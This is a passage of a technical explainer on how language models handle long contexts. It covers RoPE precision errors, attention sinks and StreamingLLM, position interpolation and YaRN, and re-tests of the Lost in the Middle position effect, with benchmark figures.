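Wu and Song (2025), in *Scaling Context, Not Parameters*, found this problem in MegaBeam, a model that accepts 512,000 tokens. In long needle tests, where it had to recall a number hidden in filler text, the model kept dropping the last digit, giving 741811 instead of 7418118. They traced the fault to bfloat16 position indices and fixed it by computing the rotations in 32-bit arithmetic.

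This precaution does not remove all the error. In *When Precision Meets Position*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) computed Llama-2-7B's rotations in 32-bit arithmetic, but their fast attention program required queries and keys in bfloat16, so these were rounded after rotation. Shifting every position by the same amount changes the rotation angles, which changes the rounding errors. Shifting texts of 4,096 tokens changed the attention weights in bfloat16, but not when the whole computation used 32-bit numbers. Nearly all of the change involved the first token, and the error in its scores grew with the length of the text.

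Attention weights can change without changing a model's answers. In the bfloat16 tests by Zhang and colleagues, the RoPE models stayed within 2.2 points of their unshifted accuracy. The ALiBi models, from the BLOOM family, did much worse at a shift of 1,024 because of how they compute the penalty. They add a number proportional to the earlier token's index rather than subtract one proportional to distance. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, because adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the softmax output, but the rounding error grows with the index.

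Those prompts had at most about 3,000 tokens, so they don't show what happens in much longer ones. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on windows of 128,000 tokens that held several documents, with a mask that stopped tokens from attending to other documents. Restarting the position count at each document should make no difference under RoPE, yet it raised the score at full length on RULER, a set of long-context tasks, from 64.31 to 65.75. With a different mix of training texts, the gain was only 0.14. RULER scores also fluctuate during training, although the team averaged over five saved versions of each model. Wang and colleagues suggest that RoPE may act partly as an absolute encoding in bfloat16, but say this needs further testing.

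## Text longer than the training length: attention sinks and rescaled positions

A model with RoPE gives the same answer wherever the numbering of its tokens starts, but it can still have trouble with a text longer than any in its training. Some pairs of tokens are then further apart than any pair it trained on, and the model divides each new token's attention among more earlier tokens.

### Perplexity past the training length

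Press and colleagues tested this when they introduced ALiBi. They trained the same small model on Wikipedia text with four position encodings, then gave it longer and longer inputs. One encoding used the original transformer's sine and cosine vectors. Another, the T5 bias, adds a learned number to each attention score according to distance, with a single number for all distances past a certain point. These are the perplexities of the models trained on 512 tokens:

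| Input length (tokens) | Sine and cosine | RoPE | T5 bias | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 20.05 | 20.07 | 19.65 | 19.73 |
| 712 | 24.86 | 19.79 | 19.10 | 19.14 |
| 1,012 | 43.54 | 21.37 | 18.79 | 18.73 |
| 3,512 | 178.97 | 35.54 | 22.91 | 18.40 |
| 12,512 | 373.17 | 69.70 | 64.94 | 18.31 |
| 15,512 | 406.01 | 79.25 | out of memory | 18.31 |

The sine and cosine model began to fail after about 50 extra tokens and the RoPE model after about 200. ALiBi's perplexity kept falling, but that could happen without the model using the longer context. The test text was cut into separate pieces, and the first tokens of each piece are hard to predict because they have almost no context. Longer pieces mean fewer such tokens, so average perplexity falls even if the model makes no use of text more than 512 tokens back.

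When Press and colleagues gave every prediction the full amount of context, the ALiBi model's perplexity was 17.98 with 512 tokens and 18.30 with 3,072. The model gained nothing from the extra text, though it did not break down. ALiBi's penalty on distant tokens may be part of the reason. Even in the head with the weakest penalty of the eight, a token 3,000 places back loses nearly 12 points from its attention score.

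Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that MPT, a family of models that use ALiBi, also broke down on texts vastly longer than the training length.

### Dropping the first tokens, or keeping them

Xiao and colleagues wanted a chatbot that could run indefinitely. As a model writes, the software keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with every token, and there are several ways to handle it once the text passes the training length.

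With full attention, the program keeps all earlier tokens, and perplexity rises sharply once the text exceeds the training length. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, measured this on books with LLaMA 7B, which has a training length of 2,048 tokens. Its perplexity was 7.20 at 2,048 tokens and over 1,000 at 4,096. The rise is much steeper than in the small RoPE model above, so the severity of the failure varies a lot between models.

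A sliding window keeps only the most recent tokens in the cache. When Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens with a window of 1,024, its perplexity was 5,158. Its predictions began to collapse as soon as the book's first tokens dropped out of the cache. This is surprising, because nearby text contributes most to prediction and the model never has to handle a distance longer than the window.

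The third method keeps the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, and its perplexity on the same book was 5.40. Xiao and colleagues named it StreamingLLM, and its perplexity stayed stable over texts of 4 million tokens.

These results separate two causes of failure. Full attention breaks down even though it keeps the first tokens, so dropping those tokens can't be the cause. The sliding window fails even though it covers only distances well within Llama-2's training length of 4,096 tokens, which rules out unfamiliar distances.

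To avoid both problems, StreamingLLM numbers tokens by their place in the cache. If the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 and the model is processing token 9, StreamingLLM numbers these eight tokens 0 to 7. If it used their positions in the original text, the distance to the first four tokens would keep growing and soon exceed the training length.

Another remedy is to recompute the whole window for each new token, so that the window's oldest token becomes the first token of the text. This also gives good perplexity, but StreamingLLM was up to 22.2 times faster.

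Models differed in how much damage dropping the first tokens did and in how many of those tokens were needed to repair it. This table gives perplexity on 400,000 tokens of books. The cache held 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the others.

| Model | No first tokens kept | One | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
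| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |

Xiao and colleagues recommend keeping the first four tokens, but only Llama-2 needed more than one. Falcon and Pythia got noticeably worse without any of them but did not collapse.

### Fluent output without the dropped text

StreamingLLM restores fluency but not access to text that has left the cache. In the board minutes example, the warehouse rent appears 6,000 tokens before the end of the question. A cache of 2,048 tokens no longer holds the rent when the model answers, so the model may well give a wrong figure in a fluent sentence.

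Xiao and colleagues tested this with a version of Llama-2-7B adapted to 32,000 tokens. They fed it lines of information, asked a question at regular intervals and varied how far back the answer lay. With a cache of 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 85.8% when the answer was 460 tokens back, 75.3% at 1,840 tokens and zero at 2,300, when the answer had left the cache. The tokens still in the cache had attended to the older text when they were processed, so in principle they could have preserved some of it, but this did not help the model answer correctly in this test.

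A larger cache let the model find answers further back, but accuracy still fell with distance inside the cache. With a 16,384-token cache, accuracy was 77.7% when the answer was 460 tokens back, 28.5% at 13,800 tokens, and zero at 18,400, which is outside the cache. The larger cache also did slightly worse than the small one when the answer was close.

StreamingLLM did worse than simple truncation when the start of a document mattered. On questions about long stories, Llama-2-7B-chat scored 18.7 with truncation, which kept only the first and last 1,750 tokens. It scored 11.6 with StreamingLLM, which kept the first four tokens and the latest 3,496. The score rose to 18.2 when StreamingLLM kept the first 1,750 and the latest 1,750 instead.

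The method suits conversations in which each question depends only on recent text. Xiao and colleagues joined school science questions into one continuous stream. Using the method, Llama-2-70B-chat answered 91.4% of the easier set correctly, about the same as when it received the questions one at a time. With a plain sliding window, it answered 0.1% correctly.

### Why attention heads need a sink

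The first tokens matter because many attention heads put much of their attention on them, regardless of what the tokens mean. Xiao and colleagues call these tokens attention sinks. In Llama-2-7B, the 4,096th token often gave the first token more than half of its attention in every layer above the bottom two. When the team replaced the first four tokens of the book with line breaks, Llama-2-13B's perplexity was 5.60, nearly as good as with the original words.

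Their explanation starts from the rule that attention weights must sum to one. Suppose a head matches each closing quotation mark to its opening one. For most tokens there is nothing to match, but the head's weights must still sum to one. If one token has a key that attracts this weight and a value vector close to zero, the weight adds almost nothing to the output. The first token is well placed for this because the causal mask lets every later token attend to it.

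If the sink then drops out of the cache, its attention weight goes to the remaining tokens. If a head had 80% of its weight on the first token, the weight on each of the others becomes five times as large. A head that had been contributing almost nothing now adds a large, mostly irrelevant vector, and this happens in many heads at once.

Xiao and colleagues suspected that Llama-2 spreads the role of attention sink over several tokens because its training texts did not all begin with the same one. They trained two models of 160 million parameters, one with an extra learned token at the start of every training text. That model had a perplexity of 18.01 with only the extra token and the latest 1,023 tokens in the cache. The ordinary model needed at least the first two tokens in the cache to get close, at 18.05. But the extra token also made the model more dependent on its sink. With no first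 tokens in the cache, its perplexity was 1,235, compared with 27.87 for the ordinary model.

### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that attention sinks stop attention from mixing information too much. Each attention layer averages information from many tokens, and repeated averaging makes the tokens' vectors more alike. A head that puts most of its weight on a sink with a small value vector leaves the other tokens' vectors almost unchanged.

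Barbero and colleagues found a clear example in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. One head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the special token that marks the start of the text. The start token had the smallest value vector and the apostrophe the largest, so the head adds little to the model's computation unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

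In another test on Gemma, they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. It spread much further without the start token. This agrees with their theory, but removing the token may also damage the model in other ways. When they trained small models with a start token always in first place and then removed it, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, raising perplexity from about 15 to 1,900. Some of the wider spread in Gemma could come from similar general damage.

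The theory also predicts stronger sinks in models with more opportunity for mixing. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters at different context lengths, on the same total amount of text. Sinks were almost absent at a training length of 128 tokens and much more common at longer ones. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, they measured the share of heads that gave the first token at least 80% of their attention weight on average. It was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion one and 78% in the 405-billion one. This trend with size is not conclusive evidence for the theory, because larger models may simply have more specialised heads that are inactive on most tokens.

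Sinks control only how much a token takes directly from each earlier token. Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, point out that information also travels indirectly, through the tokens in between. Their method reduces the attention a token gives to earlier tokens whose vectors closely match the vector of its immediate predecessor, on the assumption that those tokens' content has already arrived indirectly. They report better predictions on texts longer than the training length, with no added parameters.

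### Built-in sinks and gates

Some recent models have a sink built into the attention formula, so that no real token has to serve as one. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes this design in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS and in MiMo-V2-Flash. Each head has a learned number *b*, which enters only the denominator of the softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

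The weights on real tokens can now add up to less than one. Suppose *b* is 5 and a head has ten tokens to attend to, all with a score of 0. Together they get 6% of the weight, and the rest goes to the sink, whose share the model discards. If one of the tokens has a score of 8 instead, it gets 95%. *Heads of Security* (2026) confirms that GPT-OSS discards the sink's share without scaling up the other weights.

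An earlier proposal by Evan Miller fixed *b* at 0, which adds 1 to the denominator. When Xiao and colleagues trained a small model this way, it still relied on its first tokens, and its perplexity without them was 29,214. A learned *b* does not fully remove first-token sinks either. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found them in GPT-OSS 20B, mainly in the middle layers. The paper suggests this is because the built-in sink has no value vector and can only absorb spare attention weight, while a real first token can also add a useful constant to the output.

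*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the problem after the softmax by multiplying the attention output by a gate computed from the current token. Most gate values are close to zero, so a head can add almost nothing even though its attention weights still sum to one. Models trained this way on 3.5 trillion tokens had no attention sinks. This result indicates that a model doesn't need sinks if it has another way to bring a head's output close to zero, although Barbero and colleagues suggest that sinks may be a necessary side effect of training capable models on long contexts.

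### Why RoPE fails at new distances

Sinks explain the collapse of the sliding window. Full attention fails for another reason, which a calculation can illustrate. In RoPE, the rotation per token for dimension pair *d* is

$$\theta_d = b^{-2d/D}$$

Here *b* is a constant called the base, unrelated to the sink number above, and *D* is the number of entries in a key. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, define a pair's wavelength as the number of tokens it takes to complete a turn, which is $2\pi/\theta_d$. With the original base of 10,000 and 128 entries per key, there are 64 pairs, numbered 0 to 63. The fastest turns once every 6.3 tokens. For the slowest,

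$$\frac{2\pi}{\theta_{63}} = 2\pi \times 10{,}000^{126/128} \approx 54{,}410 \text{ tokens}$$

A training text of 4,096 tokens covers 7.5% of that turn, or 27 degrees. At a distance of 8,192 tokens, the angle is 54 degrees, which never occurred in training. The fast pairs don't have this problem because they completed hundreds of turns in training and so covered every angle. Of the 64 pairs, 18 do not complete a turn within 4,096 tokens.

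Unfamiliar angles don't necessarily produce bad scores, but nothing in training prevents it. Chen and colleagues fitted RoPE's sum of sines and cosines to random points between −1 and 1 at distances up to 2,048. Just outside that range, the fitted curve could exceed 8,000. The formula therefore allows very large scores, though this doesn't show that a trained model would produce them.

A few enormous scores could explain another of their observations, that the models also miss nearby evidence. Suppose a model with a training length of 2,048 has to answer a question at token 3,000 using a fact at token 2,900. The fact is only 100 tokens back, but the same softmax also covers tokens more than 2,048 places back. If some of those tokens get enormous scores, they take nearly all the attention weight, leaving little for the fact.

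Leaving out the position encoding does not avoid the problem. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) found that models without position encoding still form internal vectors that represent position, and that attention collapses when text runs past the context window and these vectors become unfamiliar.

### Position interpolation

Chen and colleagues proposed squeezing the longer text into the familiar range. To extend a model by a factor *s*, position interpolation divides every position index by *s* before applying the rotation. For a pair with angle θ per token, the rotation between tokens *i* and *j* becomes

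$$\frac{(i-j)\,\theta}{s}$$

Extending a LLaMA model from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens makes *s* 4, so position 8,000 becomes 2,000. All the distances are now in the trained range, but many are fractions. Scores at fractional distances are much safer than scores at distances beyond the trained range, because scores can't change much between two neighboring trained distances. Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far scores can deviate at fractional distances, which is about 600 times smaller than the bound for distances beyond the trained range.

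The model still needs some training with the new spacing. Without any, LLaMA 7B had a perplexity of 16.10 at 8,192 tokens, already far better than the unmodified model. After 1,000 training steps, its perplexity fell to 6.95, lower than the original model's 7.20 at 2,048 tokens. Training on longer texts without interpolation was much less effective. After 10,000 steps, the model could find a hidden number in at least 20% of attempts only up to 2,560 tokens away, compared with 2,048 before training. With interpolation, it could do so up to the full 8,192 tokens after 200 steps.

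Rescaling positions loses detail at short range. In the fastest-rotating pair, neighbouring tokens normally differ by 57 degrees. With *s* = 16 they differ by less than 4, which makes it harder for the model to tell the order of nearby words. Chen and colleagues found that LLaMA 7B's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, fell from 76.1% to 73.2% when its context window was extended to 8,192 tokens, and to 64.7% when it was extended to 32,768. Losses on most of the other short tasks they tested were smaller.

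### YaRN

YaRN, the method of Peng and colleagues, avoids much of this problem by treating fast and slow pairs differently. It leaves a pair alone if it turned more than 32 times within the training length, and divides its angle by *s* if it turned less than once. For pairs in between, it blends the original and divided angles. In a model with 128-entry keys and a training length of 4,096, 21 pairs keep their original speed, 18 slow down by the full factor and 25 fall in between. Nearby words therefore keep most of their separation, while the slow pairs stay within the range of angles that occurred in training.

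YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by $(0.1 \ln s + 1)^2$, which is 1.63 for *s* = 16. This sharpens the attention weights, which probably helps offset the attention lost to additional tokens. Peng and colleagues fitted the formula to the values that gave the lowest perplexity in several LLaMA models.

They compared the methods on LLaMA 7B, extended from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens with 400 steps of training on books:

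| | Original model | Position interpolation | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity with 2,048 tokens | 4.05 | 5.70 | 4.19 |
| Perplexity with 32,768 tokens | – | 3.57 | 2.77 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 51.0 | 44.8 | 48.1 |
| Choosing the likely next sentence (HellaSwag) | 77.8 | 70.2 | 77.2 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 35.7 | 25.9 | 30.0 |

MMLU questions have four options, so the model's score with position interpolation was close to chance. YaRN lowered the score less, by almost six points. Without the sharpening step, YaRN scored 32.7, so sharpening may itself lower scores on short tasks. Training on books may also have caused some of the losses.

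YaRN takes little compute. Extending Llama-2-7B from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens took 384 A100 GPU-hours, and the model had a perplexity of 2.37 at full length even though its training texts were no longer than about 65,000 tokens. But YaRN raises the length limit without removing it. A version extended to 65,536 tokens had a perplexity of 2.42 at that length and more than 10 at twice the length.

A fixed *s* also affects short prompts that don't need it. Peng and colleagues describe a dynamic version in which *s* stays at 1 up to the training length and then grows with the text's length. With this method and no extra training, LLaMA 7B had a perplexity of 3.45 at 32,768 tokens, and its perplexity at 2,048 tokens did not change. The software has to store unrotated keys, because every change in *s* changes the rotation of all earlier tokens.

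### Reaching a million tokens

Extending a model from 4,096 tokens to a million by position interpolation alone would require *s* = 244. Even the fastest pair would then turn by less than a quarter of a degree between neighbouring tokens. A common alternative is to raise RoPE's base, which leaves the fastest pair unchanged and slows the slowest pairs most.

For Code Llama, an early example, Meta raised the base from 10,000 to a million and trained the model further on texts of 16,000 tokens, for use at up to 100,000. With the new base, the slowest pair takes about 5 million tokens to complete a turn, and it stays within the 27 degrees it covered in the original training up to about 381,000 tokens. Faster pairs reach new angles sooner. Among the pairs that had not completed a turn in the original training, the fastest reaches new angles at about 112,000 tokens. In tests by Peng and colleagues,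 the 7-billion-parameter version's perplexity rose from 2.54 at 98,304 tokens to 2.71 at 131,072, which fits this calculation but does not prove that new angles caused the rise.

The companies that make the leading commercial models publish little about how their models reach a million tokens. Alibaba gave more detail about Qwen2.5-1M, a family of open models from January 2025. It raised the base and trained the models in stages on increasingly long texts, up to about 262,000 tokens. Beyond that length, the software maps distances outside the trained range back into it and applies YaRN's sharpening, with no further training. About three quarters of the million-token window therefore lies beyond the longest training text, and even within the training length, the longest distances occur least often.

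## Moving the answer through the prompt: Lost in the Middle and its re-tests

A model that accepts a million tokens may still use some parts of its window better than others. One way to check is to put one useful passage among many useless ones, move it through the prompt and see whether the answers get worse. Liu, Lin and colleagues did this in 2023 for *Lost in the Middle*. Models tended to answer best when the passage was at the start or end of the prompt and worst when it was in between, an effect now usually known by the paper's title. Re-tests in 2026 found that large models no longer show most of this effect, at least on prompts as short and simple as those of 2023.

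### The 2023 experiment

Liu and colleagues used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, such as who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. Human annotators had already found the answers in Wikipedia. For each question, the team built a prompt from 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, with the question at the end. One passage contained the answer. The others, called distractors, did not, though a search program had ranked them as highly relevant to the question. A response counted as correct if it contained any accepted answer.

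Each passage had at most 100 tokens, so even the 30-document prompts averaged only about 4,400 tokens. The team also tested each model with no documents (the closed-book score) and with only the passage that contained the answer.

They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, Anthropic's Claude-1.3 and two open models. MPT-30B-Instruct uses ALiBi, and LongChat-13B is a LLaMA model with compressed RoPE positions. These are the accuracies with 20 documents, in percent:

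| Model | No documents | Answer in 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Right document only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell 22 points when the answer moved from the first document to the tenth, which put it below its score on the closed-book test, where it had no documents. The instruction to use only the search results may partly explain why it did worse with documents than without, since it would discourage the model from answering from memory as it did in the closed-book test.

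The four models differ a good deal, although people usually describe the curve as U-shaped. GPT-3.5-Turbo was much more accurate with the answer at the start than at the end. LongChat's accuracy barely recovered when the answer was at the end. For Claude and MPT, the gap between the best and worst positions was less than five points. The 22-point drop that later papers often quote comes from the model most sensitive to position.

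A single row of the table can't separate the effects of index, distance and depth, but comparing prompts of different lengths helps a little. When the answer was in the last document, the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 16,000-token window scored 62.5% with 10 documents, 63.1% with 20 and 63.7% with 30. The answer's index and the total length roughly tripled, but the answer stayed right next to the question. When the answer was in the first document, its index stayed the same while its distance from the question tripled, and accuracy fell from 76.9% to 73.4%. The lowest score at any position tested fell much further, from 61.0% to 50.5%. Extra documents therefore lowered this model's accuracy mainly when the answer had other documents on both sides. This pattern is not universal, since MPT's accuracy when the answer was in the last document fell from 59.7% to 54.1% as documents were added.

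A larger context window made almost no difference on prompts that fit in the smaller one. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3, each with a smaller and a larger window, and the two versions of each model scored within 0.3 points of each other at every position in the 20-document test.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

The distractors appeared in order of decreasing relevance, as on a page of search results. A model might have learned that the top results are the best, which would raise accuracy when the answer came first. The team therefore shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the answer came first and rose slightly elsewhere, but the U shape remained.

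Lost in the Middle also replaced the distractors with random Wikipedia passages, which makes the passage with the answer much easier to recognise. Every model became more accurate, but position still mattered. The paper tested GPT-4 on only 500 questions because a full run would have cost over $6,000. GPT-4 did better than the other models at every position but had the same U-shaped curve.

A second task removed natural language almost entirely. The prompt held 75, 140 or 300 pairs of long random codes, and the model had to return the code paired with a given one. This requires only an exact match, with no knowledge or judgement about relevance. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length, up to about 15,000 tokens. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT did worst when the pair was in the middle, and with 300 pairs, the 16,000-token GPT-3.5-Turbo was only 45.6% accurate at its worst position. When the pair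 came early in a list of 140, LongChat tended to write a program for finding the code instead of giving the code.

### Putting the question first as well as last

The question came at the end of all these prompts. The causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones, so the model had to process every document without using the question. Liu and colleagues tried putting the question both before and after the documents, so that each document's tokens could attend to it.

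On the random codes, this made all the models nearly perfect at every length and raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score from 45.6% to 100%. This is probably because the model can now detect the match while it processes the pair, instead of having to search 300 stored pairs later.

But repeating the question barely helped on the Wikipedia questions. Accuracy rose slightly when the answer was in the first document and fell slightly when it was in any other. Matching two identical codes takes one comparison, but choosing among twenty passages on the same subject requires weighing them against each other, and the earlier passages still cannot attend to the later ones.

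Encoder-decoder models don't have that restriction on the input side, because they process the input with a separate network, the encoder, in which every token can attend to tokens on both sides. Lost in the Middle tested two of them, Flan-UL2 and Flan-T5-XXL. On inputs within its 2,048-token training length, Flan-UL2's accuracy varied by only 1.9 points across answer positions. On longer inputs, its accuracy also dropped when the answer was in the middle. The small variation on shorter inputs fits the idea that the causal mask contributes to the effect, but the comparison is loose because the models also differ in training data, size and position encoding.

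MPT-30B had a U-shaped curve even before it was fine-tuned to follow instructions, so its preference for the start of the prompt, where instructions usually appear, did not come only from that fine-tuning. The gap between its best and worst positions was nearly 10 points before fine-tuning and about 4 afterwards. Size mattered more than fine-tuning in Meta's Llama-2 family. The 7-billion-parameter models favoured only the end of the prompt, while those with 13 and 70 billion favoured both ends. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers, including Khandelwal et al. and Sun et al., saw no preference for the start because their models had fewer than a billion parameters.

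### When the input fills more of the window

Later studies with longer inputs did not always find the U shape. To find out why, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) measured input length as a share of each model's context window in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*. A 6,000-token prompt fills three quarters of an 8,000-token window but under 5% of a 128,000-token one, so the same prompt may be much closer to one model's limit than to another's.

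Veseli and colleagues found that the dip in the middle was most pronounced when the input filled up to half of the context window. As the input filled more of the window, putting the answer at the start helped less, while putting it at the end helped about as much as before. Accuracy then lost its U shape and rose as the answer moved closer to the end of the input. They also found that position affected performance on reasoning tasks largely because it affected whether the model retrieved the necessary facts.

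This could reconcile some conflicting results, since a study whose prompts nearly fill the window would find a slope, while one whose prompts fill less of it would find a U. But it doesn't fit all of the 2023 data. The 20-document prompts averaged about 2,900 tokens, roughly 72% of the window in the smaller version of GPT-3.5-Turbo and 18% in the larger one. If the 2025 result applied here, the smaller version would have favored the start less. Instead, the two scored 75.8% and 75.7% with the answer in first place, and were just as close at the other positions. Companies set the advertised window partly for product reasons, so the share a prompt fills may be only a rough guide to how unfamiliar the prompt's length is to the model.

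### The test repeated on current models

Li, Li and colleagues repeated the 20-document design with newer models in October 2026 (*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*). They used 500 questions in each of four languages, from the multilingual question set MLQA, and put the answer in the same five positions. The table shows their summary measure, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points, for models answering without an extended reasoning phase. The numbers in the Qwen3 names are parameter counts in billions.

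| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (685 billion) | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion) | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
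| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Most of the models still show the 2023 pattern of doing better with the answer at either end than in the middle, but all the gaps are much smaller than GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22 points.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less sensitive to position, but their figures support this mainly for the step from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Above 8 billion, there is little trend. DeepSeek-V4 has 200 times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B and the same average gap. In Arabic, the gap grows from 2.3 points in Qwen3-8B to more than 6 in the two DeepSeek models. GPT-5.2 has the smallest average gap, but it also differs from the others in training and developer.

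Some of the smaller gaps may be chance. Taking the best and worst of five scores always gives a positive gap, even if position has no effect on average. Suppose that moving the answer between any two positions changes the result on 10% of questions, with as many gains as losses on average. With 500 questions, the difference between two positions then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{500}} \approx 1.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

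and the expected gap between the best and worst of five positions is about 2.3 points. That is close to the English results for most of these models. With the 2,655 questions of 2023 the same calculation gives 1.0, so Claude-1.3's gap of 4.2 points was probably real. Chance would not produce a U shape in most of the models, however, so a small real effect probably remains.

Parapar (2026) examined the sampling problem in *Lost in the Evidence?*, a study of how reproducible these effects are. The choice of questions was a major source of variation, and small question sets could hide or exaggerate an effect of document order.

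The October test also used easier distractors than the original. Li and colleagues drew their 19 at random from the same question set, while the 2023 distractors were the closest matches a search program could find. A model is unlikely to mistake a random passage about a football club for the one on the Nobel Prize. The U shape also appeared with random distractors in 2023, so this difference alone would not explain why it has flattened. But the current gaps could be larger with harder distractors.

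Position mattered even less when the two DeepSeek models wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering. To find out why, Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with this reasoning than without it. Without reasoning, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting passages in about 38% of them and had not picked out the most relevant passage in about 28%. The rest had no clear explanation. But the team chose these questions by total correct answers across all five positions, so the analysis better explains why reasoning raised accuracy than why it reduced the effect of position.

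### An expired finding

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, reached a blunter conclusion a few weeks later. They retested 50 widely cited findings about language models, such as miscounted letters and invented references, on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they measured the effect in every model as a fraction of the original effect, then fitted a trend over release dates. They classed a finding as expired if the fitted value on 30 September 2026 was a fifth of the original effect or less.

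The finding that models have trouble finding facts in the middle of a long context was one of 22 that no longer held. Another 17 had weakened, eight still held and three had grown stronger.

This study has two advantages over the October one. It repeats the set-up of each original paper, and a trend over 20 models depends less on luck than the best and worst of five scores from one model. However, its verdict is about the overall trend. Queen and Zou point out that a finding can expire while the effect is still strong in some models, so someone running a small model can't assume that the order of documents no longer matters.

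A threshold of one fifth also depends on the size of the original effect. A fifth of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22-point gap is 4.4 points, which would make 21 of the 32 gaps in the October table count as expired, including every English result except the smallest model's. Of the remaining 11, five are in Arabic. If the baseline were instead Claude-1.3's gap of 4.2 points, the threshold would be about 0.8 points, and none of the gaps in the table would count as expired.

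The two studies are therefore compatible, even though one describes the effect as expired and the other found U-shaped curves in most models. In English, the best current models lose at most a few points when the answer to a simple question moves to the middle of twenty short documents. Several large models lose more in Arabic. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, has gaps of 7 to 10 points, which makes it more sensitive to position than Claude-1.3 was in 2023.

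### What a flat curve leaves untested

A flat curve means that accuracy doesn't depend much on where the answer is, but the accuracy itself can still be poor. In 2023, Claude-1.3's curve was nearly flat at 56% to 60%, yet the model scored 76% when it received only the right document. Adding 19 distractors lowered its accuracy by at least 16 points wherever the answer was. Reporting only the gap between positions would hide this loss, which was about four times as large as the gap.

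Knowledge from training can also flatten the curve. Moving a document has little effect if the model can answer the question without it. Suppose a model can answer 80% of the questions from memory and fails to use a document in the middle of the prompt 30% of the time. Moving the document to the middle lowers accuracy by only about 6 points, because the model needs the document for just the other 20% of questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo could answer 56% of the 2023 questions with no documents, and newer models can probably answer more. Li and colleagues report no scores without documents, so their results could reflect better use of the documents, better recall of Wikipedia, or both. The 2023 test with random codes avoids this problem, since no model could have learned the codes in training.

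The prompts were also short by current standards. Twenty passages of the kind used in 2023 total about 3,000 tokens, or 0.3% of a million-token window. A model that uses all parts of such a prompt equally well might still have trouble with a fact 400,000 tokens back.

These questions also tend to share words with the passage that answers them. In the board minutes example, a question about the warehouse rent would probably share "warehouse" and "rent" with the sentence that states it. A question about which commitment left the company short of cash might share no words with the relevant passages, and answering it might require facts from several meetings. Models seem able to use less of the window in harder retrieval tests, which remove the shared words or require several facts at once.

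A model whose accuracy stays flat as documents are reordered can still be sensitive to order in other tasks. Li and colleagues also tested multiple-choice exam questions, moving the correct answer from option A to option D. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 2.7 points on the Chinese documents, but by 20.8 points on the Chinese exam questions, even with a prompt to reason step by step. The larger variation may come from a preference for certain letters, because the correct answer's label changed along with its position.

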